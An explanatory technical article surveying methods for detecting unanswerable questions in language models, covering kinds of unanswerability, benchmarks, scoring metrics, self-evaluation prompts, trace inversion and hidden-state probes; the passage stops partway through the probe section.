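# Detecting unanswerable questions in language models: self-evaluation, answerability subspaces and training on labels

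## What makes a question unanswerable and how detection is scored

A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Developers train these models further to respond to questions, and the resulting models reply fluently to almost anything, including questions that have no correct answer. Researchers try to detect such questions so that the model can abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that the question has no answer.

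The cotangent of −540° is undefined, because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is zero. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) records models replying that it is 0.

### Why a question can lack an answer

In reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and has to answer from that passage alone. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use a passage on American wildlife law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and ask what the treaty was called. The passage never gives the name, but it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act a few words later, and a careless reader will give that as the answer. The treaty may well have a name that a history book could supply. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, set such questions apart from the ones they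 study because more text could make them answerable.

A math problem can be unanswerable because it leaves out a fact that can't be looked up. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Samanta has 8 points more than Mark, Mark has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find the total for all three. If Eric has *e* points, the total is 4*e* + 8, but the problem gives no way to find *e*. Models tend to assume the missing information without saying so. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) gives an example using a puzzle about consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, one of which has been erased. The puzzle was edited so that it no longer gives the starting number. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

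Other questions are complete, but nobody can settle them. Yin and colleagues include whether humans are alone in the universe, on which there is no scientific consensus, and whether one would rather be shot into space or explore the deep sea, which depends on who answers. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adds questions about the future, such as which stock will perform best in ten years. A model can respond usefully to any of these, as long as it does not present one answer as established.

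A question may also rest on a false premise. A Reddit user asked how anything can ever move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The question assumes that both forces act on the same object, but they act on different objects and so do not cancel out. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier classifications label such questions "unanswerable", and argues that a model can answer them by correcting the premise. Both sides accept that no direct answer exists, so they disagree mostly about the word. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a language model that runs on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions instead of correcting the premise. It refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

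A missing fact can be hard to tell apart from a bad premise, and a missing number is harder to notice when the question makes one up. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) adds unsupported premises to grade-school word problems, such as that Wendi sells each item for $3 or that she was born in Ohio. Only the price gives the model something to calculate with. In one example, the model pointed out that the problem contained no financial information when it was given the birthplace. When it was given the price, it did not treat that gap as a reason to question the premise.

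The cotangent example is a formal impossibility, meaning that a rule of mathematics or of a programming language excludes every answer. The square root of −9 within the real numbers is another. So is the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error because integers have no `startswith` method. Du and Hu record the reply "True" for this expression. Anyone can verify these cases from the rules alone, without searching a passage or polling experts.

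Du and Hu warn against merging formal impossibility, missing evidence and false premises into one category, because each requires a different way of establishing the right label and because interventions on models have different effects across the three. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, divide the field by why information is missing: the question omits it, the passage omits it, or nobody has it. They observe that abstention is the right response in all three cases, but that a model need not represent them internally in the same way. A detector that works on word problems may fail on open scientific questions, so it has to be tested on them.

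### Answerability and correctness

Detecting unanswerable questions does not cover the most familiar kind of error, a wrong answer to an answerable question. A question's answerability label is the same for every model, but its correctness label depends on the model's answer. Yin and colleagues tested several OpenAI models on the same collection of answerable questions. The small, early text-ada-001 answered 2.48% correctly, and GPT-4, tested on a smaller sample, answered 42.64% correctly.

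Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, sorts questions into three groups for each model: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. He tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on the questions collected by Yin and colleagues, and they correctly answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable ones. A system that abstains whenever the model seems likely to fail will therefore refuse many answerable questions along with the unanswerable ones. A cautious operator may want that, but the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A search engine or a stronger model can help with a hard question, but neither can give a value for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

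### The test sets

Each test set contains both unanswerable and answerable questions, and what a good score means depends partly on how the two kinds were obtained.

SQuAD 2.0 takes its answerable questions from an existing reading-comprehension dataset. To collect unanswerable ones, Rajpurkar and colleagues showed crowdworkers paragraphs from that dataset and asked them to write questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. Roughly half of all wrong answers to these questions, from both computers and people, exactly matched the plausible answer.

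Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, used SQuAD 2.0 and rebuilt two other datasets, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, to resemble it. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, each with an article and the paragraph in which annotators found the answer. Answerable items keep that paragraph, while unanswerable items replace it with whichever other paragraph of the article is closest in meaning to the question. MuSiQue's questions take several steps to answer, and each step has a supporting paragraph. Its unanswerable items lack the paragraph for some steps, and Slobodkin and colleagues filled each gap with the most similar available text.

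To build SelfAware, Yin and colleagues gathered 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and kept those that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. For the answerable class, they took the questions closest in meaning to these from three existing question sets. KUQ (Known-Unknown Questions) has a similar answerable class, but Amayuelas and colleagues had crowdworkers write the unanswerable questions. Its six categories are future events, unsolved problems, controversies, false assumptions, counterfactuals and ambiguous questions, so it mixes several of the kinds described above.

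In both SelfAware and KUQ, the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, so the wording alone can reveal the label. CREPE largely avoids this problem because Yu and colleagues took all of its questions from one Reddit forum, where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators then used the most upvoted comment to judge whether each question rested on a false premise.

Both math sets were built by editing ordinary problems to make them unanswerable. For UMWP (Unanswerable Math Word Problem), two annotators edited school-level problems, and three volunteers had to agree that the result was unanswerable. Most of the edits remove a quantity or make it vague. For SUM (Synthetic Unanswerable Math), OpenAI's o3-mini model edited harder problems, largely from competitions. Song and colleagues checked the SUM test items by hand because some of the edits had left a problem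 solvable.

| Test set | Why there is no answer | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | missing from the passage | 5,928 | 5,945 |
| Natural Questions, rebuilt | missing from the passage | 3,489 | 7,719 |
| MuSiQue, rebuilt | missing from the passage | 1,950 | 1,316 |
| SelfAware | mostly no known answer, or opinion | 2,337 | 1,032 |
| KUQ | no known answer, opinion, false premise, ambiguity | 3,447 | 3,437 |
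| CREPE | false premise | 6,264 | 2,202 |
| UMWP | mostly missing from the question | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| SUM, test items | mostly missing from the question | unedited originals | 246 |

The counts for SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue are those of the test data that Slobodkin and colleagues assembled.

### What a detector can read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). Each layer computes a token's hidden state from the hidden states of that token and others in the layer below. The model uses the last token's hidden state at the top layer to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

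A detector can use either the probabilities or the hidden states. The usual way to turn probabilities into a score is to average their logarithms over the model's own answer. For a question *x* and an answer of *T* tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, this answer-confidence is

$$\text{answer-confidence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Confidence is high when the model assigns high probability to each token of its answer, but it does not measure answerability. Wagner computed it for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and standardized the values. Correct answers averaged 0.77, wrong answers −0.23 and answers to unanswerable questions −0.05. The last two averages are too close to distinguish with his sample, so low confidence from this model suggests a failure but does not show whether the answer was wrong or the question was unanswerable.

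Hidden states are available before the model writes anything. Wagner and Kamiński and colleagues read them at the last token of the prompt, while Slobodkin and colleagues read the top layer at the first token the model generates. Both methods require running the model with access to its hidden states, so in practice the developer must have published the weights.

### Recall, precision and F1

The simplest scores apply when a detector makes a yes-or-no decision. Researchers in this field usually treat "unanswerable" as the positive case. Let TP be the number of unanswerable questions that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of answerable questions it flags by mistake. Then

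$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged questions that are unanswerable. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

F1 depends heavily on the share of questions that are unanswerable. A detector that flags every question has perfect recall, and on the counts in the table it would score 0.82 on the rebuilt Natural Questions, 0.67 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.47 on SelfAware. An F1 of 0.80 is therefore slightly worse than flagging every question on the rebuilt Natural Questions, but much better than doing so on SelfAware.

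F1 also refers to two different measurements. Slobodkin and colleagues score detection with the formula above, counting any attempt at an answer as a judgement that the question is answerable, whether or not the answer is right. Rajpurkar and colleagues measure how many words a system's answer shares with the reference answer, averaged over all questions, with full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable one. On their test questions, a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100 by word overlap and would score about 66 by the detection formula.

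When the detector is the model's own reply, a model's score can also depend on which replies count as abstaining. Yin and colleagues compare each reply with a list of phrases that express uncertainty, and count it as an abstention if a similarity score passes 0.75. Song and colleagues accept only the exact words "I don't know" in the place reserved for the answer. Sun and colleagues also accept an algebraic expression, so a model that replied 4*e* + 8 to the problem about Samanta would be counted as detecting that the problem is unanswerable.

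### Ranking and calibration

Many detectors produce a number instead of a decision, and a user must then choose a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores the numbers without one. Let *s* be a detector's confidence that a question can be answered, *A* the set of answerable questions and *U* the set of unanswerable ones, with *n*_A and *n*_U members. Then

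$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_A\,n_U}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in U}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\right),$$

where **1**[ ] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the chance that a random answerable question gets a higher score than a random unanswerable one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike F1, it does not shift merely because a test set contains more questions of one class. Researchers also use AUROC for correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines it as the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. A figure of 0.85 for correctness and a figure of 0.85 for answerability describe different abilities.

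Calibration is a separate matter. A detector is well calibrated if, among the questions to which it gives a confidence of about 0.7, about 70% really are answerable. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts *n* questions into *M* bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|,$$

where |*B*_m| is the number of questions in bin *m*, conf(*B*_m) is their mean confidence, and acc(*B*_m) is the share that are in fact answerable. In studies of correctness, acc(*B*_m) is the share that the model answered correctly. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* shows what bad calibration looks like in that second sense: on factual questions its confidence sat near 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

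A detector can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives two answerable questions confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and two unanswerable ones 0.85 and 0.80. Both answerable questions score higher than both unanswerable ones, so AUROC is 1. But a system that answers whenever confidence exceeds 0.5 would answer all four, so its recall and F1 for detecting unanswerable questions would both be 0. Mean confidence is 0.875, but only half the questions are answerable, so ECE with a single bin is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it rises to 0.45 with one bin for confidences from 0.8 up to 0.9 and another for 0.9 and above.

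Moving the cut-off to 0.87 makes every decision correct without changing the detector, but choosing that value requires some labelled questions. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful detector either. A detector that gives all four questions a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it does not distinguish between the questions.

### Three approaches

Slobodkin and colleagues describe the main options for detecting unanswerable questions in the introduction to their 2023 paper. One is to use the model's own confidence as a sign of whether the question has an answer, and the simplest way to get that confidence is to ask the model for it. Another is to train the model further on labelled examples. They propose that the model may already represent answerability while it produces a false answer, in which case a simple classifier could detect this from its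 hidden states.

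## Asking the model whether it can answer

In self-evaluation, researchers ask a model about its own confidence, which requires no training and usually no access to the model's hidden states. They can ask whether a proposed answer is correct, whether the model would be able to answer, or whether an answer exists. Only the last question is directly about answerability, but in the best-known method researchers ask whether a proposed answer is correct.

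### P(True)

The model first answers the question. A second prompt contains the question, the model's answer, and an instruction to judge whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" as the next token, so the model does not have to write out a verdict.

Models calculate these probabilities from raw scores called logits, one for each possible next token. If ℓ_true and ℓ_false are the logits of the two words, and the calculation ignores all other tokens, then

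$$P(\text{True})=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{true}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{true}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{false}}}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{true}}-\ell_{\text{false}})}}.$$

With logits of 2.0 for "true" and 0.5 for "false", a softmax over the two gives "true" a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same result.

The 0.82 estimates the probability that the proposed answer is correct. For an unanswerable question, an ideal estimate would be close to zero for any definite answer. But the same model produces both the answer and the estimate, so a model that takes the cotangent of −540° to be 0 may well also judge that answer correct. Ignoring the other tokens can also hide evidence that neither "true" nor "false" fits. If the model gives the word "neither" a logit of 4.0, for example, "true" has a probability of only 0.12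 among the three words, but P(True) is still 0.82. If the proposed answer is "nobody knows", however, a high P(True) is evidence that the question is unanswerable.

The method comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school math problems, filling in a missing word and writing short programs. All of these tasks have correct answers, so the experiments measured whether P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

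Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration, but improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones much less. Larger models were better at self-evaluation on almost every task. When Kadavath and colleagues kept only the answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy rose well above the overall level, and the gain grew with model size. This happened even though larger models also produce more convincing mistakes. Models of every size were better at sorting small models' answers into right and wrong than large models' answers.

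Showing the model several of its own attempts also improved its self-evaluation, considerably on tasks with short answers but less on math solutions and programs. In one prompt, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The prompt lists five attempts, including Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing unanswerability. They replaced the last option in multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the above", which became the right answer whenever the replaced option had been correct. Accuracy and calibration both fell. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and neither five nor twenty worked examples fixed this. A model can therefore be good at comparing candidate answers and still fail to reject them all when none is correct.

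Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models trained further on human feedback to act as assistants, and found them badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three sets of questions. In the example above, this would lower P(True) from 0.82 to 0.65. It would not change the order of the scores, so it would not help a detector that ranks questions badly.

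### Asking before the model answers

P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, estimates the chance that a particular model would answer a question correctly, without reference to any proposed answer. In the prompted version, the prompt contains only the question and a request such as "Can you answer this correctly?", and the score is the probability of "yes" or a percentage that the model writes. To measure the chance of a correct answer, Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times and took the share of correct answers.

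For an unanswerable question this share is zero, since no definite answer is correct. It is also zero for an answerable question that the model always gets wrong, so even a perfect P(IK) could not distinguish the two. Luck can also raise the share. A model that picked at random when asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about three times in four without knowing what a composite number is.

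Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to state how confident it was that it could answer, in steps of ten percent. Early trials showed no major gains, and their published P(IK) scores come from a trained component added to the model. These scores are not evidence of what a model without this kind of training can do when a prompt asks whether it can answer.

The wording of such a prompt determines what it detects. For a question about a forgotten village election whose result survives in a local archive, the right reply to "Do you know the answer?" is probably no, while the right reply to "Does this question have an answer?" is yes. One can also prompt the model to look for false premises before it replies. These are different tasks, and a threshold set for one has no particular meaning for another.

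### Stated confidence and agreement

A model can also state its confidence in the reply, as a percentage or in words such as "fairly sure". This works with closed models, even if their developers don't reveal token probabilities. But the stated number is generated text, and a model could produce "90%" because confident-sounding answers tend to come with high numbers. Researchers therefore need to compare the stated confidence with how often the answers are correct.

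A detector can use agreement among repeated answers instead of asking the model for a judgement. It asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and the score is the share of replies that match the original answer. With three repeats, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The score measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right.

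Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared these signals in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, using two recent models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, in September 2026. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. The researchers then asked for the probability that the answer was correct in a second request, and asked the question afresh in three more. They used no token probabilities, so their P(True) is a number the model reported when asked.

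| Model | Signal | AUROC for correctness | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek Flash | P(True), second request | 0.920 | 0.133 |
| DeepSeek Flash | agreement, three repeats | 0.765 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | confidence stated with the answer | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | P(True), second request | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | agreement, three repeats | 0.790 | 0.144 |

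Stated confidence did well for a method that takes so little compute, but the figures rest on only nine mistakes by DeepSeek Flash and eight by Claude Sonnet 5. If one of nine wrong answers moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top, AUROC would fall by 0.11. There are too few mistakes to tell whether stated confidence or P(True) is better for either model.

Agreement between repeated answers is a weak signal because a model can repeat the same mistake. All three repeats gave the same wrong answer for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. The same could easily happen with the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, whose passages contain a plausible wrong answer. A model that gives that answer once may give it every time.

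Meyer and colleagues also found that these results depend on correctness labels. A correct answer marked wrong looks just like overconfidence. They inspected every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found several that were right. In one case, the reference answer was ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, while the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting these labels and removing one question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. They did not describe a similar check of answers marked right.

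The question they removed was about where French fries come from, which is disputed. It was the only one in the sample that resembled an unanswerable question, so the remaining questions tested only whether answers were correct.

### Wording and language

A detector that uses a threshold needs scores that stay stable when nothing important has changed. To test this, Meyer and colleagues kept each question and answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one.

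Changing only the wording of the prompt moved the scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and pushed between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that showed users only the answers above 0.8 would have shown or hidden those answers depending on which of two equivalent prompts its developer had picked. No wording was better for both models. The 0-to-100 prompt raised AUROC for DeepSeek Flash from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.959 to 0.927, although with so few errors both changes could be noise.

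Language also matters in self-evaluation. A model may be prompted in English to judge a French answer to a Hindi question. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (October 2026) varied these three languages separately in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, which tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The study covered English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, and used trivia, multiple-choice exam questions and questions about the culture of particular language areas. Unlike Meyer and colleagues, they calculated P(True) from logits, using the highest logit among the spellings of "true" and the highest among those of "false".

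Changing only the language of the instruction that asks for the judgement shifted expected calibration error by up to 0.04 on average, although it cannot change whether the answer is right. French instructions gave the best calibration on all three sets of questions. AUROC moved by no more than 0.02 on average. Some individual scores changed much more. One correct French answer received a P(True) of 1.00 under English or French instructions and less than 0.001 under Chinese or Hindi ones. Yeom and colleagues kept the words "True" and "False" in English throughout, so some of the effect may come from mixing languages within the prompt.

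When the model answered in the language of the question or of the judging instruction, AUROC rose by about 0.02 to 0.03 on the trivia and culture questions. Calibration did not improve and was poor overall, with an average error between 0.27 and 0.37. A threshold chosen on English questions could therefore work quite differently for Hindi speakers, even if P(True) ranked their answers about as well as English ones.

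This study also measured correctness, but its questions probably included some that were unanswerable by accident. Reviewers checked 144 of the multiple-choice items and found major defects in 38. In 23 of these, the options no longer matched the originals, and some fractions had turned into dates. Such an item may have no correct option, in which case any answer the model picks is marked wrong.

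### Expressions of uncertainty in the reply

A detector can also leave the prompt unchanged and search the model's response for phrases such as "there is no definitive answer". Yin and colleagues used this method on SelfAware in 2023. Their experiment tested answerability because it counted an expression of uncertainty as a success for an unanswerable question and as a false alarm for an answerable one.

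Their list of uncertain phrases has 16 sentences from the replies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models, including "The answer is unknown", "It is impossible to know" and "I'm not sure". A separate program, SimCSE, scores how close in meaning successive pieces of each reply are to these sentences.

Yin and colleagues chose their similarity threshold of 0.75 by comparing the program's decisions with their own reading of 100 replies. At 0.75, everything the program flagged was uncertain, and it found 85% of the uncertain text. At 0.70 it found 90%, but only 89% of what it flagged was uncertain. The best threshold could differ for a model that uses different wording to hedge, since the reference sentences all come from two families of models.

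The list also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. "There is no scientific evidence" describes the state of human knowledge, while "I'm not sure" may describe only the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly in this experiment, so "I'm not sure" would have been an honest reply to many of them, but the scoring would have counted it as an error.

Across 20 models, larger ones generally had higher F1 scores, and training to follow instructions improved scores a great deal. Vicuna-13B, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned as an assistant, scored higher than the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The prompt also affected scores. The simplest prompt contained only the question, a second added that the model may say the answer is unknown, and a third gave six worked examples, half of them unanswerable. For davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, the examples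 improved F1 by 27.96% over the question alone.

GPT-4 reached an F1 of 75.47 on a sample of 100 questions when given the instruction and no examples. Two volunteers who had 30 minutes to judge 100 questions averaged 84.93. Yin and colleagues concluded that the best model of the time was still clearly behind people.

The human score should be read with some caution. The volunteers' recall was 78.26% and 76.81%, exactly 54 and 53 out of 69, and their precision fits the same count. So 69 of the 100 questions were positive cases, although only 31% of SelfAware is unanswerable. Either the sample was unusual, or this calculation treated answerable questions as the positive class. In both cases, labeling all 100 questions positive would give an F1 of 81.7, barely below the volunteers' score. The ten-point gap between people and GPT-4 is valid only if both scores used the same sample and the same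 positive class.

### Prompts that permit abstention

In their added instruction, Yin and colleagues asked the model for confidence and also told it that it could decline to answer. Slobodkin and colleagues measured the effect of such a hint on questions about a passage, again scoring answerability. They compared an ordinary prompt to answer from the passage with one that also specified what to write if the question had no answer.

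The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, first without the hint and then with it. The prompts contained no worked examples. The last row gives the F1 of a detector that flags every question.

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl, 11 billion parameters | 37.3 → 91.5 | 5.7 → 85.6 | 8.2 → 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 46.3 → 92.3 | 13.8 → 83.9 | 6.8 → 67.3 |
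| OPT-IML, 30 billion | 43.9 → 85.4 | 21.8 → 85.3 | 17.1 → 54.1 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

Without the hint, all three models did worse than flagging every question as unanswerable. With it, the scores on SQuAD 2.0 are excellent, but those on Natural Questions are less impressive beside the flag-everything baseline in the last row, and OPT-IML still falls short of that baseline on MuSiQue. F1 understates the result on Natural Questions. The published scores imply that Flan-T5-xxl abstained on about 3% of the unanswerable questions in that dataset without the hint. With the hint, it abstained on roughly 81% of them and about 18% of the answerable ones, so it could tell the two apart, which flagging everything cannot do.

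The hint also made the models refuse some answerable questions, which lowered their scores. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, the word-overlap score on answerable questions fell 6.7 points, from 81.0 to 74.3. Flan-UL2 lost only 1.5 points on SQuAD 2.0, but OPT-IML lost 15.9 on Natural Questions. Someone whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions could be worse off with the hint.

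The exact wording of the hint also mattered. Slobodkin and colleagues tried three versions on 400 labelled questions from each dataset: reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer, reply "N/A" if there was no correct answer, and reply "IDK" if the model did not know. The "IDK" version gave the lowest overall score for every model on every dataset. For Flan-T5-xxl on SQuAD 2.0, the score was 67.2 with "IDK", compared with 89.4 with "unanswerable" and 84.2 with "N/A". This may be because the "IDK" hint refers to the model's knowledge when the task is about the passage, but the required reply also changed, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

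Putting the hint about abstaining in the instructions worked better than including an unanswerable example. With two answerable examples in the prompt, Flan-T5-xxl scored 13.6 on MuSiQue when the instructions lacked the hint. Replacing one with an unanswerable example raised the score to 51.3, while adding the hint to the instructions instead raised it to 74.2. Without the hint, adding two answerable examples lowered OPT-IML's score on SQuAD 2.0 from 43.9 to 10.0, although the same kind of prompt helped both Flan models.

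### Searching the lower-ranked replies

When a model gives a false answer, an abstention may have been almost as probable. Slobodkin and colleagues looked for such abstentions using beam search, which builds several candidate replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Beam search normally outputs only the top candidate. In their relaxed version, if any of the final candidates was "unanswerable", "I don't know" or a similar phrase from a fixed list, it replaced the top candidate.

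For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, with no hint in the prompt, this raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4, which shows that the abstention was often among the model's most probable replies. But the score is still far below the 92.3 that the same model reached with a hint, and slightly below the score from flagging every question as unanswerable.

The number of candidates works as a threshold, since keeping more of them finds more abstentions, including some for questions that the model would have answered correctly. With seven candidates, the relaxed method lowered Flan-UL2's word-overlap score on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions from 90.6 to 86.4. The largest drop was 8.7 points, for OPT-IML on MuSiQue. Beam search lowered scores even before any search for abstentions. Flan-UL2 scored 94.7 on the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions when it built only one reply.

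### Reconstructing the question

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal what a model has assumed. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called trace inversion. The method is based on the idea that when a model answers but should have abstained, it has often answered a slightly different question from the one it received.

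The method first has the model reason through the question. It then shows the model only that reasoning and asks it to work out what the question was. A poor match between the reconstruction and the original question is a signal to abstain. In the blackboard puzzle with the missing starting number, the model assumed there were 18 numbers. A reconstruction from its reasoning would probably include the 18, which is not in the original question.

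The method combines votes from three tests to decide whether the reconstructed question matches the original. One converts both questions into vectors and measures their similarity, another asks the model to compare them, and the third uses Granite Guardian, a separate model that detects unsupported statements. The tests catch different mismatches. For example, one question described a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asked who was not comfortable using the phone. The reconstruction asked who was *more likely* not to be comfortable, which invites a guess based on a stereotype instead of asking for a fact. The vector comparison missed this small change, but Granite Guardian caught it.

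Gourabathina and colleagues tested four open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on nine datasets. Trace inversion beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 model-dataset combinations. Their score counts a decision as right if the model abstains when its answer would have been wrong, or answers correctly. The score therefore covers more than detecting unanswerable questions, which appear in only three of the datasets: the math set UMWP, the reading-comprehension set Quail, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

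UMWP is the clearest test of answerability. On it, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.778 with trace inversion and 0.501 with stated confidence. Half of UMWP's problems are unanswerable, so a model that solved all the others and never abstained would score 0.50. Stated confidence seems to have helped little on these problems, though it worked well on the trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues. The two experiments used different models and prompts, but the contrast is consistent with their having measured different things.

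Across the four models, stated confidence scored 0.13 to 0.21 lower on the datasets with unanswerable questions than on the other datasets from the same field. The gap for trace inversion was 0.03 to 0.07. Differences in difficulty may explain some of these gaps, since no two datasets contain the same questions.

Trace inversion should work best when the model invents a missing fact, because the invented fact then appears in the reconstructed question. It should work less well when the question is formally impossible. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model that reasons its way to 0 is still working on the question it was asked, so the reconstruction could match the original word for word. The method also assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that recent research has called this assumption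 into question.

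## Finding an answerability direction inside the model

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but its hidden states are the numbers it uses to calculate that answer. Several research groups have therefore searched the hidden states for a sign that a question is unanswerable.

A hidden state contains several thousand numbers, so we can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If answerable questions produce points in one region and unanswerable questions produce points in another, the line from the first region to the second gives an answerability direction. A detector judges a new question by calculating how far along that direction the question's point lies.

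### Training a linear probe

Slobodkin and colleagues tried this with the three models and three reading-comprehension datasets from their experiments on prompts. They took 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from the training portion of each dataset and gave them to the model with their passages. For each question, they recorded the last-layer hidden state of the first token the model generated. They trained a logistic regression to predict the answerability label from this state, without changing the model.

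Logistic regression assigns a weight to each number in the hidden state. For a hidden state **h**, weights **w** and a constant *b*, the predicted probability is

$$P(\text{unanswerable}\mid \mathbf{h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}},$$

where **w** · **h** means multiplying each weight by the matching number and adding up the results. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe flags a question when **w** · **h** + *b* is above zero, so **w** gives the direction and *b* sets the cut-off.

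With several thousand weights and only 800 examples, logistic regression can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so only the score on new questions is informative. Kamiński and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the labels before training. Their probes then had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on new questions, which is about chance.

As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained the same classifier on the first layer. This layer holds a fixed vector for each token, regardless of the surrounding text, so it should contain nothing about whether the passage answers the question. The table gives F1 for detecting unanswerable questions with the ordinary prompt, using the first layer and then the last.

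| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 40.1 → 89.9 | 23.0 → 86.1 | 47.4 → 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2 | 39.4 → 90.4 | 42.2 → 87.3 | 15.1 → 78.3 |
| OPT-IML | 48.4 → 82.8 | 40.8 → 85.5 | 45.6 → 75.5 |
| Flagging every question | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

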